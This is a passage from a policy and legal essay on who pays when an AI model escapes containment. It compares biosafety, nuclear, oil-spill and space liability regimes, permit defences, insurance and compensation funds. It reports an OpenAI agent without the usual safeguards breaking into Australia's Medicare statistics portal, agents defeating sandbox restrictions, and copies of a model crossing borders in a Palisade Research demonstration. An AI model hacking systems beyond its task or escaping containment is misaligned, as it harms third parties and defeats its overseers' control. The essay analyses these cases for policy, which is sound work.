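| Anthropic's policy | Chief executive and scaling officer | Some | Yes | Mostly Anthropic, with some outside review | Internal correction |
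| OpenAI's frameworks | Company leadership | Some | Yes | OpenAI and its security auditors | Penalties only where a law applies |
| Google DeepMind's framework | The company | Some | Yes | Mostly the company | Penalties only where a law applies |
| EU AI Act and code | Provider, within a binding duty | Mainly those meant for the EU market | Yes | AI Office | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
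| SB 53 | Developer | Yes, above a computing threshold | Yes, if it could get around oversight | No routine inspector | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developer | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 | State office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |

A law that enforces companies' own promises puts the company that promises most at a disadvantage, because it has the most promises to breach. A common minimum would remove that disadvantage. Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, said the company wanted mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. Such requirements would change very little if they set a minimum that every large developer already meets.

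### Does meeting the standard protect a developer?

In an American negligence case, following the rules or common industry practice is usually evidence of care but not conclusive proof of it. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which tugboats lost their barges and cargo in a storm they could have avoided if they had carried working radios to receive the forecast. Most tugs did not carry such radios, but the court still found the owners at fault because a radio cost very little compared with the cargo.

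On this reasoning, a developer can't excuse a weak sandbox by showing that its rivals' sandboxes were just as weak. A court would ask how burdensome a better one would have been. OpenAI's early experiments suggest that running the models with the software and instructions it gives to paying customers can cut their tendency to attack systems outside the test to less than 1 per cent of the original rate. If those instructions leave a model's hacking ability intact, they look a lot like the radio, an easy precaution that would have reduced the risk.

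A victim of the July attack could not use the August improvements to prove that OpenAI had been careless. California and federal courts do not allow later repairs as evidence of negligence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. But if someone is harmed afterwards, other developers will find it harder to call a precaution unreasonable once OpenAI has shown that it is possible, and so will OpenAI if it drops the precaution.

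The EU's permit defence could protect a careful operator more, but it covers only events the authorities expressly authorised. A permit to grow bacteria in a sealed laboratory does not authorise their escape through the drains, so the defence suits planned releases much better than accidents. Under the same wording, a permit to test a model in a sandbox would not cover its escape.

A legislature that wanted to reward good containment would have to write a broader defence, under which a developer that met the required level would not be liable even if the model got out. Developers and their insurers would then know in advance what was expected of them, and companies would have a reason to apply for permits and show regulators their security. It also seems harsh for the state to approve a test and then treat the company as careless for running it.

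The main argument against the defence is that it removes the reason to do more than the permit requires. Suppose a permit requires one barrier, and a second would cost $300,000 and prevent $1 million of expected harm to outsiders. The developer would have good reason to build the second barrier if it were liable for that harm, but under the defence it saves $300,000 by leaving the barrier out, and the victims bear the loss. Models also improve quickly, so containment that was adequate when the regulator approved it may be too weak six months later.

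Permits can also create false confidence that containment is adequate. The Pirbright site had a government licence to work with foot-and-mouth virus, but its drains leaked, and its occupants and the government had discussed replacing them for years without settling who would pay. A complete defence for licensed laboratories would have freed the operators from liability despite the leaks.

American law on medical devices suggests a compromise. In *Riegel v Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a patient could not use state law to challenge the safety of a heart catheter that the Food and Drug Administration had approved after its most thorough review, which took an average of 1,200 hours. In 1996 the court had allowed such claims over a pacemaker that went through a quicker process, averaging 20 hours. The court based both decisions on the wording of a federal statute, but the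 difference in scrutiny is a sensible guide for AI, and a developer that has only assessed itself should get no defence.

Even after a thorough review, the case for reducing fines and punitive damages is stronger than the case for refusing compensation. A developer that did everything the regulator asked does not deserve punishment, but its compliance is no reason for a company whose servers the model wrecked to pay for the damage. The defence should also fail if the developer withheld test results or carried on after learning that its containment had stopped working.

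### Does failing it prove fault?

Breaking the rules is generally stronger evidence of carelessness than following them is of care. In California, a court presumes carelessness if the defendant broke a law, the breach caused the injury, and the law was meant to protect people like the victim from that kind of harm. The defendant can rebut this by showing that it did what a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have done.

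The breach has to be connected to the escape. If a laboratory has no shower and its bacteria leave through a cracked drain, the missing shower has nothing to do with the leak. Similarly, a developer that filed its risk summary late has broken a rule, but the late filing didn't let the model out.

SB 53 fits this presumption poorly. It addresses catastrophes, so a developer could argue that it was not meant to protect a company from an ordinary break-in. It also requires the developer to follow a document it wrote itself. In its framework, OpenAI promised isolated environments with restricted outgoing connections, and a claimant could say the July attack showed that the promise was false. OpenAI could answer that the restrictions existed and the agents defeated them, which is broadly what its technical report describes.

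The breached promise might still help the claimant in an ordinary negligence case. American courts often let a jury consider a defendant's own safety rules as evidence of what care required, though not as conclusive proof. This gives developers a reason to write vague rules. Anthropic says it replaced detailed lists of future controls with general arguments about safety because the lists were too rigid, and that may well be right. But a list is more useful to a claimant, because it is much easier to prove that a specific control was missing than that an argument was weak.

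Inadequate security matters most in cases of theft. Kierans and colleagues note that nuclear operators remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators' security was inadequate. Suppose a law required Level 3 protection for a model and the developer had only Level 2. If a criminal gang stole the weights, that would be exactly what the missing measures were supposed to prevent. If an intelligence service with a $1 billion budget stole them, the developer could argue that Level 3 would not have stopped it either.

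### Weights that anyone can download

None of these measures can contain a model whose weights the developer has published. The EU's code of practice therefore ends its security duties for a model once the weights are public. It also exempts any model less capable than one the public can already download, on the theory that a thief would gain nothing by taking it. This means a single company can lower the required security for the whole industry by publishing a model more capable than its competitors' models.

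Biosafety law covers the deliberate release of organisms under a separate directive, 2001/18/EC. Before each release, a company must submit an assessment of the risks to people and the environment and get consent. It is supposed to proceed in steps, from the laboratory to a small field trial and then to larger ones, taking each step only if the last one went well. A company that wants to sell the organism must also have a plan to monitor it, and the first consent to sell lasts at most ten years.

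For AI, the duty that replaces containment would mostly apply before publication. The publisher should have to test the model as a criminal would use it, by retraining it to remove the safeguards, connecting it to tools, and checking whether it can break into machines and copy itself. OpenAI did part of this before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that it still fell short of the High rating.

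The publisher could then release the model in stages, first through its own servers, then as copies for vetted researchers, and finally as a public download. At each stage it could still cancel the next. Before the public download, it could also warn security teams about the kinds of weakness the model finds easily.

Monitoring would be weaker than it is for crops, because an inspector can visit a field but not every computer that runs a downloaded model. Ending consent after ten years, or even sooner, would stop new downloads from official sites but wouldn't affect the copies people already had. Most of the assurance therefore has to come from tests before release, and someone other than the publisher should review those tests for any model that might be able to spread by itself.

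Publishers object that such a review would slow research and favour large companies that can afford the tests. It would also do little about models published in countries without the rule. Exempting models that are clearly weaker than those already available would reduce the burden. Foreign models are harder to address, but a country could still require cloud companies within its borders to check the most dangerous ones before hosting them.

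The permit defence would suit a release much better than an escape, because the authority would have approved the release itself. A publisher that had disclosed its tests honestly could reasonably ask for protection if the model later did something that neither it nor the regulator had expected. The victim of a self-propagating agent built from that model would then have to seek redress from the person who launched the agent or the state that allowed the release.

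## Who pays when the operator is unknown, insolvent or abroad?

Liability for the harm an escaped model does is worth little if the operator cannot pay for all of it, cannot be identified or is in another country. Suppose an agent does $800 million of damage and a court holds a start-up with $50 million liable. The victims recover about 6% of their losses. The start-up also had little reason to prevent damage beyond $50 million, because it could never have paid for it.

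### What the treaty leaves to each state

Articles 6 to 11 of the Supplementary Protocol, published by the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, let each state decide whether to set exemptions, deadlines for claims and caps on costs, and whether to require insurance. They do not affect an operator's right to recover its costs from others, or states' responsibility under general international law.

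None of these articles contains an amount or a number of years. The treaty also does not specify who pays costs that exceed a cap or that a bankrupt operator cannot pay. The public would have to pay them, or nobody would repair the damage.

Many governments and campaign groups had wanted compulsory insurance or an international fund, like the one for oil spills. Telesetsky (2011) reports in *The 2010 Nagoya-Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol* that these proposals failed because industry feared they would raise the price of modified crops and animals. Delegates settled the dispute only in the last days of the talks, by agreeing on what the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Curtain raiser* calls an "enabling clause". This became Article 10, under which states "retain the right" to require financial security, as long as they respect their other international obligations, including those on trade.

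Article 10 also required a study, which the law professor Michael Faure wrote. The CBD Secretariat's *Study on Financial Security Mechanisms* (2021) found that insurers were very reluctant to cover damage to biodiversity from modified organisms. Insurers set premiums by multiplying the chance of a loss by its likely size, and they knew neither for this kind of damage. They also need many customers to spread the risk, and only a few companies develop modified organisms. Many policies excluded these organisms altogether, even for fairly predictable losses, such as one farmer's crop mixing with another's.

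The study concluded that self-insurance, meaning a company's own reserves, seemed to be the only security available for this kind of damage. Self-insurance costs almost nothing until something goes wrong, and the company keeps its incentive to be careful. But if the company goes bankrupt, other creditors may take the reserves first. British offshore oil operators partly solve this problem through an association that covers pollution claims of up to $250 million and lets members rely on their own reserves only if they have a high credit rating.

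Faure thought risk pooling, in which companies agree in advance to share one another's losses, could suit new and highly technical risks. The members often understand the danger better than an insurer, and they have a reason to watch each other. Pools work best with a few similar members. Offshore oil pools never had much success, because the largest companies did not want to guarantee the debts of small ones. Frontier developers are few and understand the technology, but they are fierce rivals and would have to show one another their security measures.

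### A contract among seed companies

While governments argued about the treaty, six large companies wrote their own scheme. BASF, Bayer, Dow, DuPont, Monsanto and Syngenta agreed by contract to pay for damage their modified organisms did to biodiversity. *A Compact (Contractual Compensation Mechanism) Concerning Recourse in the Event of Damage*, a note from their trade association, CropLife International, says the idea came largely from a question the companies kept hearing: "If your products are so safe, why don't you stand behind them?"

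Under *The Compact* (2010), only a state can claim, and only for damage within its borders. The state must submit evidence that a member's organism did measurable, significant harm to a species or ecosystem. It then takes the claim to arbitrators under the rules of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. A member can't block the case by refusing to sign the arbitration agreement, because the scheme's executive director would sign for it. The member may have to pay even if it had taken reasonable care.

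The limits are in special drawing rights (SDRs), a unit based on several major currencies and worth roughly $1.40. A company pays at most 30 million SDRs, a little over $40 million, to repair the damage from a single incident, or 15 million if it only compensates the state. The limit for all the incidents one organism causes is 150 million SDRs. A state must claim within three years of when it knew or should have known of the damage, and within 20 years of the organism's first approval or release.

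The member companies do not guarantee one another's debts, and they have no shared fund. A member that caused a quarter of the damage pays a quarter of the cost, even if whoever caused the rest is bankrupt or missing. No state is publicly known to have made a claim, so nobody knows how well the scheme would work if one did.

An AI version would be most useful for victims abroad. Frontier developers could promise to arbitrate with any government or company whose systems their models had entered. More than 170 countries, including the United States, have joined a 1958 convention that requires their courts to enforce most foreign arbitration awards. A victim in Brazil could therefore avoid arguing about which country's court should hear the case. But the victim would receive nothing if the model's developer had not signed, or if nobody could identify the model.

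### Compensation funds

In 2004 Denmark set up a fund to compensate farmers whose crops become mixed with genetically modified ones. Danish officials described it to the Parliament of Western Australia's *Inquiry into Mechanisms for Compensation for Economic Loss to Farmers* (2018). Anyone growing modified crops pays 100 kroner (about €13) a hectare each year. A neighbour can claim if modified material makes up more than 0.9 per cent of the harvest, the level at which EU law requires a label. The neighbour's field must also be within a set distance of the modified crop, 225 metres in the officials' example for maize.

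Government inspectors can take samples within three days, and a laboratory can analyse them within a week. The fund pays the difference between the price of a labelled crop and an unlabelled one. An organic farmer may also receive money until the land regains its organic status. The farmer is paid without a lawsuit, and the authority then takes over the farmer's claim and can try to recover the money from the grower whose crop spread.

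Greenpeace thought the fee too low, and the food industry thought it unfair to charge growers at all. Neither view had been tested by 2018, because nobody had grown genetically modified crops commercially in Denmark and the fund had collected nothing.

When a tanker spills oil, its owner pays first, up to a limit, and must carry insurance. The international oil pollution funds, financed by a levy on companies that receive oil by sea, cover losses that exceed this limit or that the owner can't pay. They pay even if nobody can identify the ship, provided the claimant proves that the oil came from one. An AI fund could likewise pay a victim who proves that an escaped model did the damage, even if the victim can't prove whose model it was.

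If five developers each spent $20 billion a year on computing power, a 0.1 per cent levy on that spending would give a compensation fund $100 million a year, enough to pay 1,000 small companies $100,000 each to clean up their servers. Where investigators could identify the developer responsible, the fund would recover the money from it.

A laboratory can detect modified maize in a week, but no equally simple test distinguishes an AI agent's break-in from a human hacker's. If the fund accepted weak evidence, it could pay for ordinary cybercrime. A levy on computing power would also charge careful and careless developers the same rate. According to the CBD Secretariat study, the main weakness of funds is that contributions rarely reflect how much risk each company creates. Charging more to developers with poor containment would help, but someone would first have to inspect them.

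### How American nuclear insurance works

The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 deals with accidents too large for any one company to pay for. American nuclear operators needed insurance to attract investors, and private insurers would cover only a small part of a possible disaster. The act now has two layers of cover:

- Each large power plant must carry $500 million of private liability insurance, a level in force since 2024.
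- If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country contributes up to about $158 million per reactor, whoever caused it. An operator need not pay more than about $25 million per reactor in any one year.

With roughly 95 reactors, the two layers total $15 billion to $16 billion. Operators owe nothing above that, and Congress must decide what to do. The money covers anyone who may be liable, including suppliers, so victims do not have to divide the blame among several companies. If an accident is serious enough, operators also give up some defences, including the argument that they were not at fault.

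Within days of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers began paying the living expenses of families who had left the area. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No accident has needed the second layer, but that layer may not be enough for the worst accidents. Compensation for the Fukushima disaster in Japan has exceeded ¥10 trillion, or more than $60 billion. Kierans and colleagues point out that a cap on liability does not limit the harm itself.

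Shared liability gives nuclear plant operators a reason to check one another. In 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident, they set up a body that inspects plants and compares their performance. AI developers in a similar pool would have the same reason to object if a rival restarted a test that had already led to break-ins.

However, there are far fewer frontier developers than reactors. If five developers wanted a second layer of $15 billion, each would have to promise $3 billion. The largest could probably afford this, but a single disaster might hurt investors' confidence in all of them just as the payments came due. Nuclear operators also need a licence, which the government can refuse to a company without insurance. Most countries have no such licence for frontier AI, so a developer could stay out of the pool.

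The table compares what an AI version of each scheme would do for a victim.

| Model for the scheme | Who would pay | Operator unknown | Operator insolvent | Operator abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Compact | The responsible developer | Nothing | Nothing beyond any security it holds | Pays if it signed |
| Danish fund | All developers, through a levy | Pays | Pays | Pays, but may not recover the money |
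| Price–Anderson | The developer's insurer, then all members | Pays if the model clearly came from a member | Pays | Pays only if it belongs to the pool |

### What insurers cover

A company attacked by an AI agent may have cyber insurance, which commonly pays for investigating a break-in and restoring systems, whether the intruder was a person or a program. The insurer can then sue whoever was responsible, so the first big claim against a developer might come from a victim's insurer. But victims pay the premiums for this insurance, and many small businesses don't have it.

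Cover for developers is harder to find. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that insurers can add to general business policies to exclude harm from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a much broader exclusion for several kinds of professional cover. But Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and specialist firms such as Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company sell policies for failures by chatbots and agents. These policies mainly suit businesses that use AI, and the cover they offer is small compared with the damage a self-propagating agent could do.

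The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought insurance of up to $300 million for AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. It also reported that OpenAI had considered setting money aside to insure itself. Both amounts would be small compared with the losses from a major disaster.

Insurers worry most about many losses at once. They can afford a large claim from one company because thousands of others are unlikely to claim in the same week. That is no longer true if one model escapes and attacks 10,000 companies. Unlike the seed companies' insurers, AI insurers now have some data on past losses, from the incidents of 2026, but models improve so quickly that last year's losses are a poor guide to next year's.

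### Should cover be compulsory?

In 2020, the European Parliament proposed strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI. Its proposal would have capped liability at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some other losses. The European Commission left compulsory insurance out of its own 2022 proposal, which it later withdrew.

If private insurers will not cover a catastrophe, the government could. Cristian Trout proposed in 2024 that the government insure AI developers against such losses and charge each a fee based on the risk it creates. The Netherlands did something similar for terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Insurers and reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) covered the first €700 million, and the government covered another €300 million for a fee. According to the CBD Secretariat, the fee was so high that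 private companies expanded their own cover, and the government cut its share to €50 million.

One objection is that insured companies take less care, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose a developer's test has a 10 per cent chance of doing $50 million of harm, so the expected loss is $5 million. A better sandbox costs $1 million and halves the chance. A rich developer without insurance would buy the sandbox to save $2.5 million in expected damages. A fully insured developer paying a fixed premium would save nothing by buying it. If that developer had to pay 20 per cent of any loss itself, it would save only $500,000, which is less than the sandbox costs.

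But a poor developer without insurance also has too little reason to be careful. If it owns only $10 million, the better sandbox saves it $500,000, because it could not pay the other $40 million in damages anyway. Compulsory insurance could therefore make a poor developer more careful, provided the insurer inspects the sandbox and cuts the premium by about $2.5 million. A flat premium would cover the damages the developer can't pay, but it would not make the developer more careful.

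Another objection is that compulsory insurance lets insurers decide who may develop AI. The study for the biosafety treaty warned that insurers could become "de facto licensors". A legislature can reduce this danger by also accepting bank guarantees, membership of a pool, or self-insurance by financially strong companies. These options would help large developers more than start-ups, which would still depend on what insurers were willing to sell.

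### The Medicare breach

None of these schemes existed for AI when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website on 19 June 2026. Somebody had asked the agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It then hacked the website, which publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

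The agent found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, personal information or login details. The direct harm seems to have been small, although the government still had to investigate and secure the portal.

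Documents tabled in the Australian parliament in November show how slowly the news travelled:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after reviewing billions of old runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge, keeps for tips from the public |
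| 11 September | Staff first read the email, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of the breach |

OpenAI caused most of the delay. It took 83 days to send the email, including four weeks after its own staff had recorded the incident. The prime minister's office heard nine days after that. The email sat in the general inbox for less than two of those days, and the agency spent about four more, including a weekend, checking that the weakness was real. The Cartagena Protocol requires each member to name a contact for notices about escaped organisms, and a similar list of contacts for AI could get a warning read sooner at very little cost.

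Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that disclosure of the Medicare portal breach had taken "way too long", according to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026). He described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and raised the delay with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Three other government systems may also have been compromised, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026). In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament and described new safeguards, as White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

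Australia had several ways to seek more than an apology, but none was easy. It could prosecute, because Australian hacking law applies when the effects are felt in Australia. Prosecutors can sometimes prove a company's intent through its culture, but they would have to show that OpenAI's culture encouraged or tolerated break-ins. Even after a conviction, Australia might be unable to collect a fine from OpenAI's assets in California, because the state's law on recognising foreign money judgments does not cover fines.

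That law does cover ordinary damages. Services Australia could therefore sue for its costs in Australia, where the damage occurred, and ask a Californian court to enforce the judgment, or it could sue directly in California. In either country it would face the usual difficulties with negligence and purely economic loss, and the sum at stake would probably be modest.

The government may have the most leverage outside the courts, because OpenAI wants to do business in Australia. A country can make access to its market conditional on promises about future harm. Australia plans dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027, which could require developers that sell there to accept claims in Australian courts and keep enough money or insurance in the country to pay them. This requirement would not affect a developer that sells nothing in Australia, and developers may leave a small country rather than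 comply.

### When a state must answer

Australia could also have asked whether the United States was responsible. Under general international law, a state is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. A private company's acts do not normally count as acts of its home state. The main exceptions arise when the company exercises government powers, acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or does something the state later adopts as its own.

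If an American intelligence agency lost control of its own hacking agent, the United States would probably answer for what the agent did, as long as the intrusion breached international law. OpenAI's agent was doing private research, and nobody has suggested that the US government directed it.

A state can also be responsible for failing to stop harm from its territory. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), British warships hit mines in Albanian waters and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible, without finding that it had laid the mines, because it must have known about them and gave no warning. The court said that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used to harm other states.

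A claim over the Medicare breach would probably fail the knowledge requirement, because American officials are not known to have heard of the breach in June. A claim would be stronger if a government did nothing after learning that a particular company's agents kept breaking into foreign systems. But states disagree about whether this duty applies online. Australia has said that a state should take reasonable steps to stop harmful activity on its territory if it knows about the activity and is able to stop it. Britain has said that state practice has not yet established a specific binding rule of this kind for cyberspace.

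Even a good claim might never reach a court. The United States has not accepted the International Court of Justice's general jurisdiction since 1986, so Australia could normally sue it there only with US consent or under a treaty that covered the dispute.

Under a 1972 space treaty, a state is liable for any damage on the ground caused by an object it launches, regardless of fault. The rule also covers private launches. In 1978 a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canada asked for about C$6 million towards the search and clean-up, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981. A similar treaty for AI could make a state liable for harm done by models trained on its territory. Victims would have a solvent defendant, and governments would have a strong reason to supervise their developers. But the countries with the most powerful AI industries would have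 the most to lose by signing it.

### A copy that keeps moving

Launches are easy to trace to a country, but an escaped copy may run in several countries before anyone notices it. In Palisade Research's demonstration, copies crossed three borders in under three hours. For example, a model could escape from a laboratory in California, run on a hijacked computer in Finland and attack a hospital in India.

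Finland can have the computer switched off, but the developer is American and the victim is Indian. If Finnish officials know about the copy and do nothing, India could argue that Finland has breached the duty from *Corfu Channel*. If they act promptly, Finland pays for removing a model it had no part in making. A treaty like the Supplementary Protocol would let Finland bill the operator. For now, Finland would have to rely on its ordinary law and hope an American court would enforce the claim.

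Rather than wait for Finland, India could try to delete the copy remotely. But governments disagree about whether entering a computer in another country without permission violates that country's sovereignty. France thinks it can be a violation, while Britain doubts that sovereignty creates a separate rule against such intrusions. Deleting the copy could also destroy evidence or the computer owner's files.

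The hospital's claim would be complicated even if everyone knew which developer had lost control of the model. Courts in the EU normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurred, while American courts often weigh how closely each jurisdiction is connected to the case. If the copy attacked victims in 30 countries, the developer could face 30 different standards of care and time limits. An arbitration scheme or an international fund could replace these with one set of rules, but only for the developers and countries that joined.
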